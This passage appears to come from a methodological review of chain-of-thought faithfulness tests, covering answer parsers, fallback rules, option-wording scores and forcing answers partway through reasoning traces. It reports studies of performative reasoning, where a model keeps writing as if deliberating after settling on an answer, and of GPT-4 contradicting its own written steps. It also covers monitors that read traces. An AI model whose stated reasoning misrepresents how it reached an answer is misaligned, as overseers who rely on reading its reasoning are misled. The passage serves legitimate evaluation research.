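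In an accuracy test, a reader that corrects mistakes makes the score too high. In a faithfulness test, it could hide the effect of a mistake inserted into the chain, because a capable reader may ignore the mistake and return the original answer. Jo and colleagues recommend that the model under test restate its own answers, which at least keeps another model's knowledge out of the result.

### How parsers compare with human readers

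*EuroLLM-22B* (2026), the technical report on a European open model, checked a set of regexes against a human annotator. The annotator judged 1,200 replies from three other models, 100 replies for each model on each of four tasks. Every prompt asked for the answer in the form "the answer is X". The report also tested three large language models as judges and averaged their verdicts. On the three multiple-choice tasks, the readings gave these accuracies:

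| Task | Model | Regex | Model judges | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 88.7% | 89% |
| MMLU | Qwen3-32B | 79% | 84.0% | 85% |
| MMLU | Gemma 3 27B | 80% | 80.0% | 80% |
| MMLU-Pro | Llama 3.3 70B | 56% | 66.3% | 66% |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen3-32B | 59% | 73.7% | 73% |
| MMLU-Pro | Gemma 3 27B | 59% | 61.0% | 59% |
| GPQA | Llama 3.3 70B | 42% | 49.3% | 50% |
| GPQA | Qwen3-32B | 54% | 64.0% | 62% |
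| GPQA | Gemma 3 27B | 46% | 46.3% | 46% |

The regexes extracted Gemma's answers perfectly but lowered Qwen3-32B's score by up to 14 points. *EuroLLM-22B* attributes the difference to formatting, since bold, italic or boxed answers could fail to match the patterns and Gemma kept more strictly to the requested form. On MMLU, the regexes put Gemma one point ahead of Qwen3-32B, whereas human reading put it five points behind. A one-point lead on 100 questions means little by itself, but on MMLU-Pro the regexes turned a 14-point difference between the two models into a tie.

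The report also gives correlations between the regex and human verdicts, and these reveal what kind of mistake the regexes made. For Llama on MMLU, the correlation is 0.8055. If the regex missed five of the 89 right answers and never credited a wrong one, the correlation would be

√[(0.84 × 0.11) / (0.89 × 0.16)] = 0.8055

The same calculation reproduces the published correlation in every row of the table, so the regexes missed some right answers but never counted a wrong answer as right. They missed 14 of Qwen3-32B's 73 right answers on MMLU-Pro, or 19%. If they missed wrong answers equally often, they extracted no usable option from about a fifth of that model's replies.

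The model judges stayed within about two points of the human on these tasks, but their verdicts miss some answer changes. Each judge saw the question, the reply and the correct answer, and reported only whether the reply was correct, not which option the model chose. If the model switched from B to D and both were wrong, the judge would mark both replies wrong and the change would go unrecorded. To get an answer-change rate, an experimenter could instead show the judge both replies and ask whether they choose the same option.

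A language model can also extract the chosen option from a reply, but it makes mistakes of its own. Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025), in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, found that extractors based on language models are prone to systematic errors, while traditional evaluation methods often underestimate what models can do. An experimenter can count the replies from which a regex extracts nothing, but if a model parser named an option for a reply that contains none, the invented answer would look like any other data.

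Molfese and colleagues found a trade-off between strict format instructions, which make answers easier to extract, and free-form writing, which improves reasoning. In a faithfulness study, such instructions could therefore change the chain of thought being studied. Jo and colleagues had mixed results when they required a format. For the Qwen3 models on MMLU-Pro, their instructed-format rule did worse than answer-is-correct, even though its prompt followed the Qwen3 developers' advice.

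### Fallback rules

When a parser finds no answer, many pipelines use a second method, such as passing the reply to another model, choosing an option at random, or comparing the probabilities of the permitted letters. The dataset then combines answers from different methods in a single column.

Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, say that standard multiple-choice evaluation usually falls back on a random option. Their method replaces the option letters with identical dashes and asks the model to write out the full answer. Regexes extract the final answer, and if they fail, the method takes the last sentence of the output. A small embedding model then finds the option closest in meaning. Nowak and colleagues report rarely needing the last sentence.

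Across 13 open models and five question sets, the method cut the variance in accuracy between different option orders to about a third on average. That would help in a faithfulness test, where unstable answers look like an effect of the reasoning. But for Qwen3-14B, the variance nearly tripled or rose even more on three of the five sets. The method also changes the labels, the form of the answer and the matching together, so the average improvement can't be credited to extraction alone.

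Matching by similarity always returns an option because one is always the closest, so even a refusal or a last sentence that stops mid-argument gets an answer. The experimenter could set a minimum similarity and record anything below it as a parse failure.

Fallbacks are especially problematic when one condition uses them more than the other. A model tends to write a short reply that a regex can read when it answers without reasoning, but more replies may need the fallback when the model is given reasoning or damaged reasoning. A question's two answers then come from different extraction methods, and any disagreement between the methods counts as an effect of the reasoning.

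### How parse failures change the rate

Accuracy tests conventionally mark parse failures as wrong, but answer-change tests have no equivalent rule because they depend on which option the model chose.

Suppose a test asks 1,000 questions, and every answer parses in the first condition but 20% fail in the second. Among the 800 questions with two parsed answers, 80 answers change, which is 10%. The reported rate depends on what happens to the other 200:

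| Treatment of failures | Calculation | Reported answer-change rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 80 / 800 | 10% |
| Counted as unchanged | 80 / 1,000 | 8% |
| Counted as changed | (80 + 200) / 1,000 | 28% |
| Replaced by one of four options at random | (80 + 150) / 1,000 | 23% |

In the last row, a random option matches the first answer a quarter of the time, so 150 of the 200 failures appear as changes. In general, let f be the share of failures, c the rate of change among parsed questions, and k the number of options. Random replacement then gives

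(1 − f)c + f(1 − 1/k)

With ten options, as in MMLU-Pro, the 23% becomes 26%. Random replacement is much less harmful in an accuracy test, where guessing on 20% of four-option questions adds 5 percentage points to accuracy by chance.

Other fallbacks can produce a smaller error or one just as large. If the failed questions also have a true change rate of 10%, and a second model extracts their answers but picks a wrong option 5% of the time, the reported rate is about 10.9%. A restricted letter readout that always returns A would bring the rate back to 23% if the answers in the first condition are spread evenly over four letters.

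Dropping the failures gives the correct change rate only if answers to the failed questions would have changed as often as the parsed ones. That is doubtful, because a model is more likely to ramble or hesitate on questions that are hard for it, where reasoning also matters most. Without that assumption, the true rate could be anywhere from 8% to 28%. The width of this range always equals the failure rate, so readers can calculate it for any paper that reports how many replies failed to parse. If a second model had a 15% change rate among parsed answers and only 2% failures, its range would be 14.7% to 16.7%. Because this falls inside the first model's range, we couldn't tell from these figures which model changed its answers more often.

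The experimenter must also choose how to score questions where extraction fails in both conditions. Such a question counts as unchanged if the experimenter treats "no answer" as an answer of its own, but as changed if any failure counts as a change.

### Damaged reasoning and failed parses

Many faithfulness tests make the model's text harder to parse. Cutting a chain short often removes the sentence that states the answer, and the model may resume its reasoning instead of answering and run out of tokens. An inserted arithmetic error can lead to a number that isn't among the options. If the model tries to correct the error, it may name several letters, and Jo and colleagues found that extraction rules handle this kind of self-correction poorly.

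Jo and colleagues didn't damage any reasoning, but some outputs reached the token limit before the private reasoning had ended, mostly because the model had begun to repeat itself. They applied each model's best extraction rule to these unfinished outputs:

| Model | Rule | Share of outputs unfinished | Right | Wrong | No answer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | answer-is-correct | 2.8% | 37.1% | 32.2% | 30.7% |
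| Qwen3-14B | answer-is-correct | 2.9% | 33.8% | 22.6% | 43.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | last-extract | 6.2% | 42.1% | 53.6% | 4.4% |
| R1-Llama-8B | flexible-extract | 6.7% | 26.6% | 65.7% | 7.8% |
| R1-Qwen3-8B | answer-is-correct | 6.8% | 25.5% | 19.2% | 55.3% |

The answer-is-correct rule requires a concluding phrase, so it often found nothing. The two rules that accept any suitable letter nearly always found one, but the letter was usually wrong. Failure rates would probably be lower in a cutting test, because most of these outputs had fallen into a loop and an experimenter who cuts a chain normally adds a cue for the answer. Still, less than 7% of outputs in the original runs were unfinished, while a test that cuts every chain leaves all the chains unfinished.

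A parser that rarely fails to extract an answer can still extract the wrong one. Suppose a chain discusses options A to D in turn and then settles on B. If the experimenter cuts it during the discussion of C and the parser takes the last letter in the text, the recorded answer is C, whatever the model would have said. A parser can also miss a real change in the answer. If the experimenter inserts a mistake early in a chain but leaves the final "The answer is (B)" in place, a parser that searches the whole transcript may extract that old answer instead of the model's new one. Searching only the text that the model writes after the intervention avoids both errors.

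If heavier damage causes more failures, the treatment of failures can create a trend. In this invented example, 10% of the parsed answers change however much of the chain the experimenter removes:

| Share of chain removed | Parse failures | Failures dropped | Counted as unchanged | Counted as changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a quarter | 2% | 10% | 9.8% | 11.8% |
| half | 10% | 10% | 9.0% | 19.0% |
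| three-quarters | 30% | 10% | 7.0% | 37.0% |

Counting extraction failures as changed answers produces a curve that rises steeply as more reasoning is removed, as expected if the model relies on its chain of thought. Counting them as unchanged produces a slight decline. Replacing them with random options would also produce a rising curve, from 11.3% to 29.5%, but the finished dataset would contain no record of the failures.

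Some of these failures may be real effects of damaging the reasoning. A model that can no longer reach any answer without its reasoning did depend on it in some sense. But a model that switches from plain text to bold type after an interruption has changed only the format of its answer. A parser that can't handle bold type counts both cases as failures, so the failure count alone can't separate them. Reading a sample of the failures from each condition would show which kind is more common.

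## Scoring the wording of each option

Scoring the wording of each option needs no parser and always returns an answer. The usual version doesn't show the model the option letters or the competing options, so the score can't be affected by a habit of picking A or by the order of the options. These are advantages for a faithfulness test, but the score also depends on how long and how common an option's wording is, and different corrections for this often give different answers for the same question.

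*Chain of Thought Still Thinks Fast* (2024) uses "cloze" for a different method, scoring option labels after listing the options, which is a letter-probability readout.

### Four rules for comparing options

As before, S_k is the summed log-probability of option k's tokens after a cue such as "Answer:". Four rules for comparing these scores are common:

- raw: S_k
- per token: S_k divided by the number of tokens in the option
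- per character: S_k divided by the number of characters
- relative to the prior: S_k − log P(option k | "Answer:")

The prior is the probability of an option's wording without the question. The last rule therefore measures how much the question raises that probability, a quantity related to pointwise mutual information (PMI).

In this invented example, the question is "What keeps soup hot longest on a winter walk?" and the right answer is a Dewar flask, a bottle with a vacuum between its walls. Without the question, the three wordings have log-probabilities of −6, −17 and −11. The character counts include the space before each option.

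| Option | Tokens | Characters | Raw | Per token | Per character | Relative to prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a cup | 2 | 6 | **−5.0** | −2.50 | −0.83 | +1.0 |
| a Dewar flask | 5 | 14 | −9.0 | **−1.80** | −0.64 | **+8.0** |
| a cardboard container | 3 | 22 | −7.5 | −2.50 | **−0.34** | +3.5 |

The raw rule picks the cup because its wording is short and common. The per-character rule picks the cardboard container because the long words in that option each take only one token. The other two rules pick the flask.

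### Competition from answers that aren't listed

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) popularized the fourth rule. In its example, the question is what a human should use to submerge himself in water, and the only sensible option is "whirlpool bath". A language model spreads its probability over every possible string, so "bathtub" takes probability that would otherwise go to the listed wording. A wrong option such as "puddle" can then score higher, even if the model puts most of its probability on some kind of bath. Dividing by the prior compensates for rare wording. Holtzman and colleagues estimate the prior after a short phrase typical of the task, such as "the answer is:", because they found that estimates without context varied wildly.

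Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *OLMES*, a proposed standard for evaluating language models, later compared all four rules on 15 base models, which have had no instruction tuning. These are the accuracies from both studies:

| Question set | Models | Raw | Per token | Per character | Relative to prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy | GPT-3 175B | 73.5% | 67.0% | not tested | 63.3% |
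| ARC Easy | 15-model average | 77.0% | 76.5% | 78.7% | 70.0% |
| ARC Challenge | GPT-3 175B | 40.2% | 43.2% | not tested | 45.5% |
| ARC Challenge | 15-model average | 43.7% | 46.4% | 47.3% | 49.0% |
| OpenBookQA | GPT-3 175B | 33.2% | 43.8% | not tested | 58.0% |
| OpenBookQA | 15-model average | 33.0% | 44.2% | 42.5% | 54.1% |

Holtzman and colleagues found that correcting for the prior raised GPT-3's accuracy by 25 points on OpenBookQA and lowered it by 10 on ARC Easy. They also found that choosing the option with the highest prior, without looking at the question, gave 10.6% accuracy on OpenBookQA and 36.2% on ARC Easy, where guessing would give about 25%. Common wording tends to be wrong on OpenBookQA and right on ARC Easy, which may explain why removing its influence helped on one and hurt on the other. The gain on OpenBookQA may therefore partly reflect the question writers' choice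 of incorrect options, not just competition between synonyms.

Competition can't always change the answer. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, derived a test for this. If the listed options have total probability M, competition cannot change the winner when

1 − M < P(top option) − P(second option)

If two options have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.35, the top option would win even if the remaining 0.10 all belonged to synonyms of the other one, because the gap between them is 0.20. But in the soup example, the three options total only 0.7%, and "a thermos" could easily have more than that.

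Listing the options in the prompt raises M. When Wiegreffe and colleagues listed the options and gave instruction-tuned models two solved examples, competition could have affected at most 5% of predictions on any of their three question sets. But accuracy did not always rise with M, and listing the options substantially reduced accuracy for the base models OPT 30B and GPT-3 curie. Correcting for the prior helped when the prompt left out the options, but generally reduced accuracy for models that did better with the options listed. There is therefore little reason to correct for the prior in a faithfulness study that lists the options for current chat models.

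### Wording or letters

Gu and colleagues also ran each model with lettered options. In these results, the wording scores are relative to the prior for ARC Challenge and OpenBookQA, and per character for ARC Easy:

| Model | ARC Challenge, letters | ARC Challenge, wording | ARC Easy, letters | ARC Easy, wording | OpenBookQA, letters | OpenBookQA, wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 24.1% | 31.4% | 24.0% | 63.4% | 26.0% | 40.4% |
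| Falcon 7B | 27.2% | 49.7% | 25.3% | 80.6% | 27.8% | 55.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 52.6% | 54.2% | 70.6% | 84.0% | 54.8% | 57.8% |
| Llama 2 13B | 67.3% | 56.2% | 85.0% | 85.9% | 65.4% | 60.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79.3% | 57.1% | 92.4% | 86.6% | 77.2% | 56.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 93.7% | 69.0% | 97.7% | 89.6% | 93.4% | 69.0% |

Falcon 7B and Llama 3 70B are old models, but their results show why no single readout suits every model size. Falcon 7B answered four-fifths of the ARC Easy questions correctly when scored by wording, but was at chance when scored by letter. Llama 3 70B made almost five times as many errors on ARC Challenge when scored by wording as when scored by letter. Scoring by wording also cannot properly handle an option such as "none of the above", and other phrasings of a good answer take probability away from the listed option.

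OLMES recommends running both formats and reporting the better score. This makes sense for comparing what models know, but a faithfulness study can't choose the better format separately for each condition. If a study scored Llama 3 70B's no-reasoning answers on OpenBookQA by wording, and the model's answers after reasoning were as accurate as its letter answers, at least 24% of answers would change even if the reasoning had no effect.

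Compression tests by Abbas and colleagues suggest, though only by analogy, that the choice between scoring letters and scoring wording matters more than the choice of length correction. The changes they measured with raw and per-token wording scores correlated at 0.60, close to the maximum of 0.62 that noise allowed. The changes measured with letter scores and per-token wording scores correlated at 0.10. Averaging the letter scores over every rotation of the options raised this only to 0.13, so position bias doesn't fully explain the disagreement.

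### What evaluation software reports

According to *multiple choice normalization*, an undated EleutherAI post from the developers of lm-evaluation-harness, the software reports two accuracies for every multiple-choice task. "acc" uses each option's raw score, and "acc_norm" divides that score by the option's length in bytes, which for plain English text equals its length in characters. EleutherAI left out per-token scores because they depend on how a model splits text into tokens. Gu and colleagues reply that this dependence matters little, since the score only has to rank the options within one model.

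*Probability Metric + New Normalization*, a code change to Hugging Face's evaluation tool lighteval, added per-token scoring and scoring corrected for each option's prior probability. Its contributors found that per-token scoring worked better for most languages other than English.

The length corrections remain disputed. In *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias*, Oostermeijer (2026) found that dividing by length often over-corrects and favours long answers, as the per-character rule does in the soup example. Oostermeijer proposes calculating each option's probability under an explicit prior over answer length. This method needs no extra passes through the model, and on the benchmarks tested it left less length bias than raw or length-normalised scores.

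Results reported under the same benchmark name can come from different readouts. Gu and colleagues found two published scores for Llama 3 8B on "25-shot ARC-Challenge", 78.6% from scoring the answer letters and 60.2% from scoring the wording of each option. A faithfulness paper that reports ARC results should state which readout it used and, if it scored wording, which correction it applied.

### How a chain of thought affects the wording scores

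A brief search found no faithfulness study that scores the wording of options. Faithfulness studies still use these question sets, though. *CASE* (2026) measures early answering and the effect of filler tokens on both parts of ARC, and tests transfer to OpenBookQA. The effects described below are predictions based on how the scores work, not findings.

Suppose a chain ends with "the answer is (C)". If the test scores letters, the model can copy the C, as happens with the 2023 Anthropic prompt. If it scores the options' wording, the model has to connect C with its wording, which is impossible if the prompt doesn't list the options. Even if the prompt lists them, the most probable continuation after "Answer:" is likely to be another C. All the wordings may then become improbable together, with their order still determined largely by length and familiarity. The test could record no change although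 the model would have written a different answer after reasoning, so the wording score would understate how much the answer depends on the chain.

Repetition can have the opposite effect. Language models tend to repeat text already in their context, so an option's wording usually becomes more probable once the chain contains it. This can happen even when the chain rejects the option, as in "a cup would let the heat escape".

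The soup example can show both problems. Suppose one chain explains that a vacuum between two walls keeps heat in, without naming any option. The raw scores become −5.5 for the cup, −6.0 for the flask and −11.0 for the container. Suppose a second chain only lists the three options, and repetition adds 1.5 to the log-probability of every token. The raw scores are then −2.0, −1.5 and −3.0.

| Rule | No reasoning | After the argument | After the bare list |
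|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | cup | cup | flask |
| Per token | flask | flask | flask |
| Per character | container | flask | flask |
| Relative to prior | flask | flask | flask |

With raw scores, the bare list changes the answer but the argument does not. The flask gains most from the list because it has five tokens to repeat. The per-token rule avoids this distortion when every token gains equally, since every average then rises by the same amount. Real repetition is less even, because once a model has begun to repeat a phrase, the remaining tokens can become almost certain. This favours longer options under the per-token rule too.

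An experimenter could measure the effect of repetition by replacing the chain with a text that mentions every option equally often but argues for none. Answers that change after this text are not evidence that the model used its reasoning. The experimenter would also have to check for chains that reach the right answer but word it differently from the option. A chain that settles on "a thermos" may lower the score of "a Dewar flask", because the model now assigns more probability to "thermos".

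The prompt used to estimate the prior can include the chain or leave it out. If the prompt contains only "Answer:", the correction is the same with and without reasoning, and the score still includes any gain an option gets from having its wording repeated in the chain. Including the chain cancels much of that gain, but also much of the chain's real influence on the answer. A faithfulness test needs to preserve that influence, so it is better to leave the chain out and check for repetition separately.

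### When a probable answer overrides the reasoning

The prior probability of an answer can also affect what a model writes. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) asked GPT-4 to decode words in shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. The model decoded one letter per line and then wrote the whole word. For example, if the steps gave S, T, A and Z, a model that favours probable words might finish with "STAY".

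Because each step yields one letter, the experimenters could compare the word the steps spelled out with the final answer. They used 100 common words such as "mariner" and 100 nonsense strings such as "xcbrouw", each seven letters and two tokens long.

| Shift | Correct answer | Steps right, final answer wrong | Steps wrong, final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 places | common word | 7 of 26 | 34 of 74 |
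| 4 places | nonsense string | 14 of 21 | 1 of 79 |
| 13 places | common word | 1 of 16 | 55 of 84 |
| 13 places | nonsense string | 9 of 16 | 19 of 84 |

GPT-4 wrote something else more than half the time when the steps correctly spelled a nonsense string, and it often wrote the correct word when the steps misspelled a common one. Prabhakar and colleagues conclude that the model relied too heavily on how probable an answer was in advance. Nonsense strings may also be harder to assemble from separate letters, and the counts don't show what GPT-4 wrote instead. Wrong steps led to right answers more often with a shift of 13 places than with a shift of 4, probably in part because of memorisation, since 13 is by far the most common shift in online text.

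GPT-4 nevertheless needed the written steps. When the experimenters told it to write asterisks in place of the decoded letters, its accuracy fell to about its level without a chain of thought. An answer-change test that removed the steps would therefore show that the final answer depended strongly on them, even though it often contradicted what they spelled out.

The results of this experiment suggest a drawback of correcting for the prior. Abandoning its own reasoning because another answer is more familiar is a real failure of faithfulness by the model, and a score that removes the advantage of familiar wording could hide it. The model wrote its answers freely, so the results don't measure the error of any option-text readout.

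## Forcing an answer partway through a reasoning model's trace

The chains of thought in the 2023 Anthropic study averaged four sentences, but a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens of private reasoning, called a trace, before it replies. Experimenters can therefore ask for its answer at hundreds of points. Several studies from 2026 did this to find out when a model settles on its answer. On easy questions, the forced answer often matches the final one from the start of the trace. Researchers disagree about whether the model has decided by then or is guessing because the experimenter made it answer.

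### From a trace to a series of answers

A reasoning model ends its trace with a special end-of-thinking token and then writes the reply that the user sees. Experimenters can insert this token themselves:

1. The model answers the question normally, and the experimenters save its trace and final answer.
2. They divide the trace into steps, usually sentences or paragraphs.
3. At each step, they give the model the question and the trace so far, add the end-of-thinking token, and begin the reply with an answer prefix such as "Answer:".
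4. They read the model's answer from the letter probabilities or from the text it writes next.

Forcing an answer after each step of an n-step trace gives a series of answers A₀, A₁, …, Aₙ, where A₀ is the answer before any reasoning. To do this, experimenters have to write inside the model's turn. This is easiest with open models, which all four studies discussed at length below used.

*Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) gives prompts for two ways of forcing the answer. In one, the experimenters close the thinking after the partial trace, begin the reply with "Answer:", allow four more tokens, and take the first option letter. In the other, they send a new chat request with thinking switched off, tell the model not to solve or explain anything, and allow 48 tokens. The second method works through an ordinary chat interface, but the model then answers a different prompt from the one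 that produced the trace.

### Two studies with nearly the same readout

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for what they call performative reasoning, in which a model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as if still working it out. They tested DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, both open models from 2025 that are well behind current ones. The questions came from MMLU-Redux, a version of MMLU with its errors marked, and GPQA-Diamond, a harder subset of GPQA.

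For R1, the answer prefix is the start of a JSON record, ending just after the quotation mark that opens the value of the "answer" field. The model then generates one token at temperature zero. The original prompt asked for the final answer in this format, so R1 might have started its reply this way even without the prefix.

Boppana and colleagues chose the prefixes that most often made the model answer with a letter immediately, and recorded a letter's score only if the letter was among the 20 most likely next tokens. This rule can overstate the model's confidence, because any missing letter's share of the probability goes to the letters on the list. A prefix that almost always produces a letter avoids parse failures but also leaves the model no way to show that it has no answer yet.

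The study compared the forced answers with two other predictions of the reasoning model's final answer. One came from a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations, and the other from a monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the trace so far and either predicted the answer or replied "N/A" if the text did not clearly indicate one. Accuracy here means agreement with the reasoning model's final answer, whether or not that answer was correct.

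On MMLU-Redux, forced answers and probes were highly accurate from the start of the trace, while the monitor reached similar accuracy only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started out much less accurate and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues summarised this contrast using the difference between how steeply the accuracy of forced answers and of the monitor rose along the trace. The difference is large when forced answers are right from the start, because their accuracy then has little room to rise. For R1, it was 0.505 on MMLU-Redux and 0.010 on GPQA-Diamond. The contrast between the two datasets was much weaker for GPT-OSS-120B, with values of 0.334 and 0.185.

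How low R1 started on GPQA-Diamond is unclear. In one description, all three methods start near chance, about 25%. But in a separate comparison, the probe and the forced answer were both wrong only 40% of the time at the start, and the forced answer was right slightly more often when they disagreed. That implies the forced answer at the start matched the final one on between 30% and 60% of the questions.

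In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) counted how often the forced answer changed along the trace. They tested four Qwen3 models and GPT-OSS-20B on 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions, each reduced to four options, and on three other tasks. They forced an answer after every sentence, whereas Boppana and colleagues had used paragraphs.

They describe the method in general as sampling an answer, but for multiple choice they recorded the most probable letter after a JSON prefix of the same form as R1's. Because the two studies extract answers in nearly the same way, differences in their results are more likely to come from the models, the questions, and the summaries they used.

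| Model, multiple choice | Answer never changed | Changes per question | Changes per question, smoothed | Share of trace after the last change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 58.6% | 3.59 | 0.61 | 35.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50.5% | 4.30 | 0.80 | 35.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 55.4% | 3.11 | 0.64 | 35.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 67.9% | 2.17 | 0.44 | 40.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high effort | 56.1% | 2.16 | 0.63 | 47.0% |
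| GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort | 50.3% | 2.91 | 0.75 | 35.7% |

Every model gave the same forced answer throughout the trace on at least half of the questions. The last column seems to cover only the remaining questions. On another task, choosing a software tool, Qwen3-4B's answer never changed in 97.7% of cases. If traces without a change counted in full, the corresponding share for that task would be close to 100%, but it is 41.3%.

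In traces where Qwen3-4B's answer changed at all, it changed almost nine times on average, often for only a sentence or two. To remove these brief changes, Datta and colleagues smoothed each series of forced answers by requiring an answer to last for a set number of sentences before it counted. Suppose the forced answers are C, C, C, B, C, D, D, D, D. The raw series changes three times. If an answer has to last three sentences, only the change to D counts, starting at the third D.

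Smoothing removed 83% of Qwen3-4B's answer changes on multiple choice. It can also remove a real change. If the model reaches its final answer only in the last two sentences, it does not hold that answer long enough for smoothing to keep it, so the smoothed series ends on a different answer from the one the model gave.

The abstract reports that Qwen3-4B's answers changed in only 32% of queries. This figure is an average over four different tasks and apparently uses the smoothed series, since the raw results average 37% when weighted by the number of questions. In the raw results, the answer changed at least once for 2% of the tool choices, 41% of the multiple-choice questions and 81% of the numeric problems. In a separate test on GPQA-Diamond, the answer changed for 64.5% of the questions, with an average of 10.9 changes per question. When the answer did change, 45.7% of the trace came after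 the last change, which is within the table's range for the MMLU-Pro questions.

How far through a trace an answer settles, as a percentage, also depends on how much the model writes afterwards. An answer that settles at token 1,000 is a quarter of the way through a 4,000-token trace but halfway through a 2,000-token one. *Concise-9B* (2026), which studied a model with shorter traces, forced an answer every 2,048 tokens. The median answer became fixed 56% of the way through that model's traces, against 36% in the comparison, because its traces ended sooner after the answer had formed.

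### When the end-of-thinking token does not end the thinking

Both studies allowed the model one token for its answer. If the model can write freely after the inserted end-of-thinking token, it may continue to reason. *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning* (Koh, Choi and colleagues at KAIST, 2026) measured how often this happens, as part of research on saving computation by stopping a trace early.

They used two stopping methods. DEER stops when the model gives a trial answer with enough confidence, and DynaSoR stops when three trial answers in a row agree. The experimenters then inserted the end-of-thinking token and let the model write its reply. In some replies, the model carried on reasoning and produced a second end-of-thinking token before it gave its answer. This table shows how often that happened, with reply lengths for GPQA-Diamond, the only multiple-choice set among their five benchmarks:

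| Model | Stopping method | Second token, average of five benchmarks | Second token, GPQA-Diamond | Median reply with a second token | Median reply without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | DEER | 2.2% | 1.0% | 601 tokens | 257 tokens |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | DynaSoR | 2.5% | 0.0% | none | 202 tokens |
| Qwen3-14B | DEER | 1.3% | 3.5% | 4,209 tokens | 813 tokens |
| Qwen3-14B | DynaSoR | 2.8% | 3.0% | 4,657 tokens | 930 tokens |
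| R1-Distill-14B | DEER | 16.3% | 9.1% | 964 tokens | 138 tokens |
| R1-Distill-14B | DynaSoR | 28.4% | 18.2% | 1,691 tokens | 146 tokens |
| QwQ-32B | DEER | 33.9% | 12.1% | 4,486 tokens | 204 tokens |
| QwQ-32B | DynaSoR | 22.8% | 10.1% | 3,241 tokens | 237 tokens |

The two 14-billion-parameter models behave very differently, so size alone doesn't explain the pattern. No model produced a second token after ending its own trace. These percentages include traces that models ended themselves, so the rates are higher among traces that the experimenters stopped. For R1-Distill-14B, the average among traces stopped by DynaSoR was 43%.

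Earlier cuts also made continued reasoning more likely. When DEER removed at least 90% of R1-Distill-14B's trace on MATH, a set of competition problems, the model produced a second token about 40% of the time. A faithfulness test that cuts every trace, sometimes near its beginning, could therefore produce more continued reasoning than these averages suggest.

The extra text looks like the reasoning the cut removed. For R1-Distill-14B, nearly all occurrences of "Wait", which reasoning models often write before they reconsider, came before the second token. The length of the extra text also correlated at 0.67 with the amount of reasoning removed.

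The extra reasoning probably changed some answers. Koh and colleagues suppressed much of it by making R1-Distill-14B pay more attention to the inserted token. On the 99 MATH problems where the model had resumed its reasoning under DEER, accuracy then fell from 91.9% to 79.8%. On the other 401 problems, the same intervention raised accuracy from 86.3% to 89.5%, so the fall is unlikely to come from general damage to the model. The evidence for multiple choice is much weaker, since the number of correct answers fell by only one among the 18 affected questions on GPQA-Diamond.

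The problem can be worse when the comparison is with no reasoning at all. When Koh and colleagues gave QwQ-32B an empty trace, it produced another end-of-thinking token in 60% of its replies on average. Those replies averaged 4,794 tokens, compared with 636 after a complete trace. Qwen3-14B never produced another end-of-thinking token in this condition, but its replies also grew, from 822 to 2,903 tokens. The prompt had told both models to reason step by step, and they evidently did so in the visible reply. An experimenter who took the final answers from these replies would be comparing two conditions that both contain reasoning.

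A suitable answer prefix mostly prevents this. When Koh and colleagues began R1-Distill-14B's reply with a template for a boxed answer, the average rate of second tokens under DEER fell from 16.3% to 1.6%. On GPQA-Diamond it fell from 9.1% to zero, and the average reply shrank from 550 tokens to 3. Forbidding the second token instead made replies longer and lowered accuracy, which suggests that the model kept reasoning without marking where it stopped. Checking for a second token can therefore miss some continued reasoning.

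### Two dates for one decision

A one-token readout allows no further reasoning after the prefix, whereas a freely written reply may contain some. The two can therefore give different dates for the same decision. In this invented example, the trace has ten steps and the model's final answer is D:

| Steps of the trace provided | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable letter | B | B | B | B | D | D |
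| Answer in a free reply | B | D | D | D | D | D |

The change appears between steps 6 and 8 when measured with the letter readout. In free replies it appears between steps 0 and 2, because the model needs only two steps from the original trace and can write the rest of the argument in its reply. Researchers using free replies would conclude that most of the trace was unnecessary, even though the model had written similar reasoning again.

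As in the no-reasoning condition, the letter readout is the better test of whether the removed reasoning mattered, because the model has no chance to replace it.

The rate of continued reasoning gives a rough idea of how much agreement with the final answer could differ between free replies and letter probabilities. Suppose the model resumes its reasoning in 18% of replies, as R1-Distill-14B did on GPQA-Diamond with DynaSoR, and half of those replies reach the final answer when the most probable letter would not have. Agreement would then be 9 points higher with free replies. Nobody has measured the share assumed here to be half, because Koh and colleagues did not compare their replies with letter probabilities. Their findings mostly don't affect the letter readouts of Boppana and colleagues and of Datta and colleagues, since neither group allowed a further reply.

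### Reading the final answer from internal states

Researchers can use probes to look for an early answer without forcing one. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) tried to reproduce the early readability reported in *Reasoning Theater*, using a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, meaning it was trained on R1's output. They sampled 1,000 MMLU-Redux questions, and the model reached a final letter within 4,096 tokens on 670 of them.

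A quarter of the way through the trace, the probe recovered the final letter with an accuracy of 0.294, barely above the 0.267 from always choosing the most common letter. By the end of the trace, its accuracy was 0.915.

Han and colleagues' replication used one small model instead of R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. Their probe used only a 64-token window, while the original probes used the whole trace up to that point. Their limit on trace length was also much lower than the 30,000 tokens Boppana and colleagues allowed R1.

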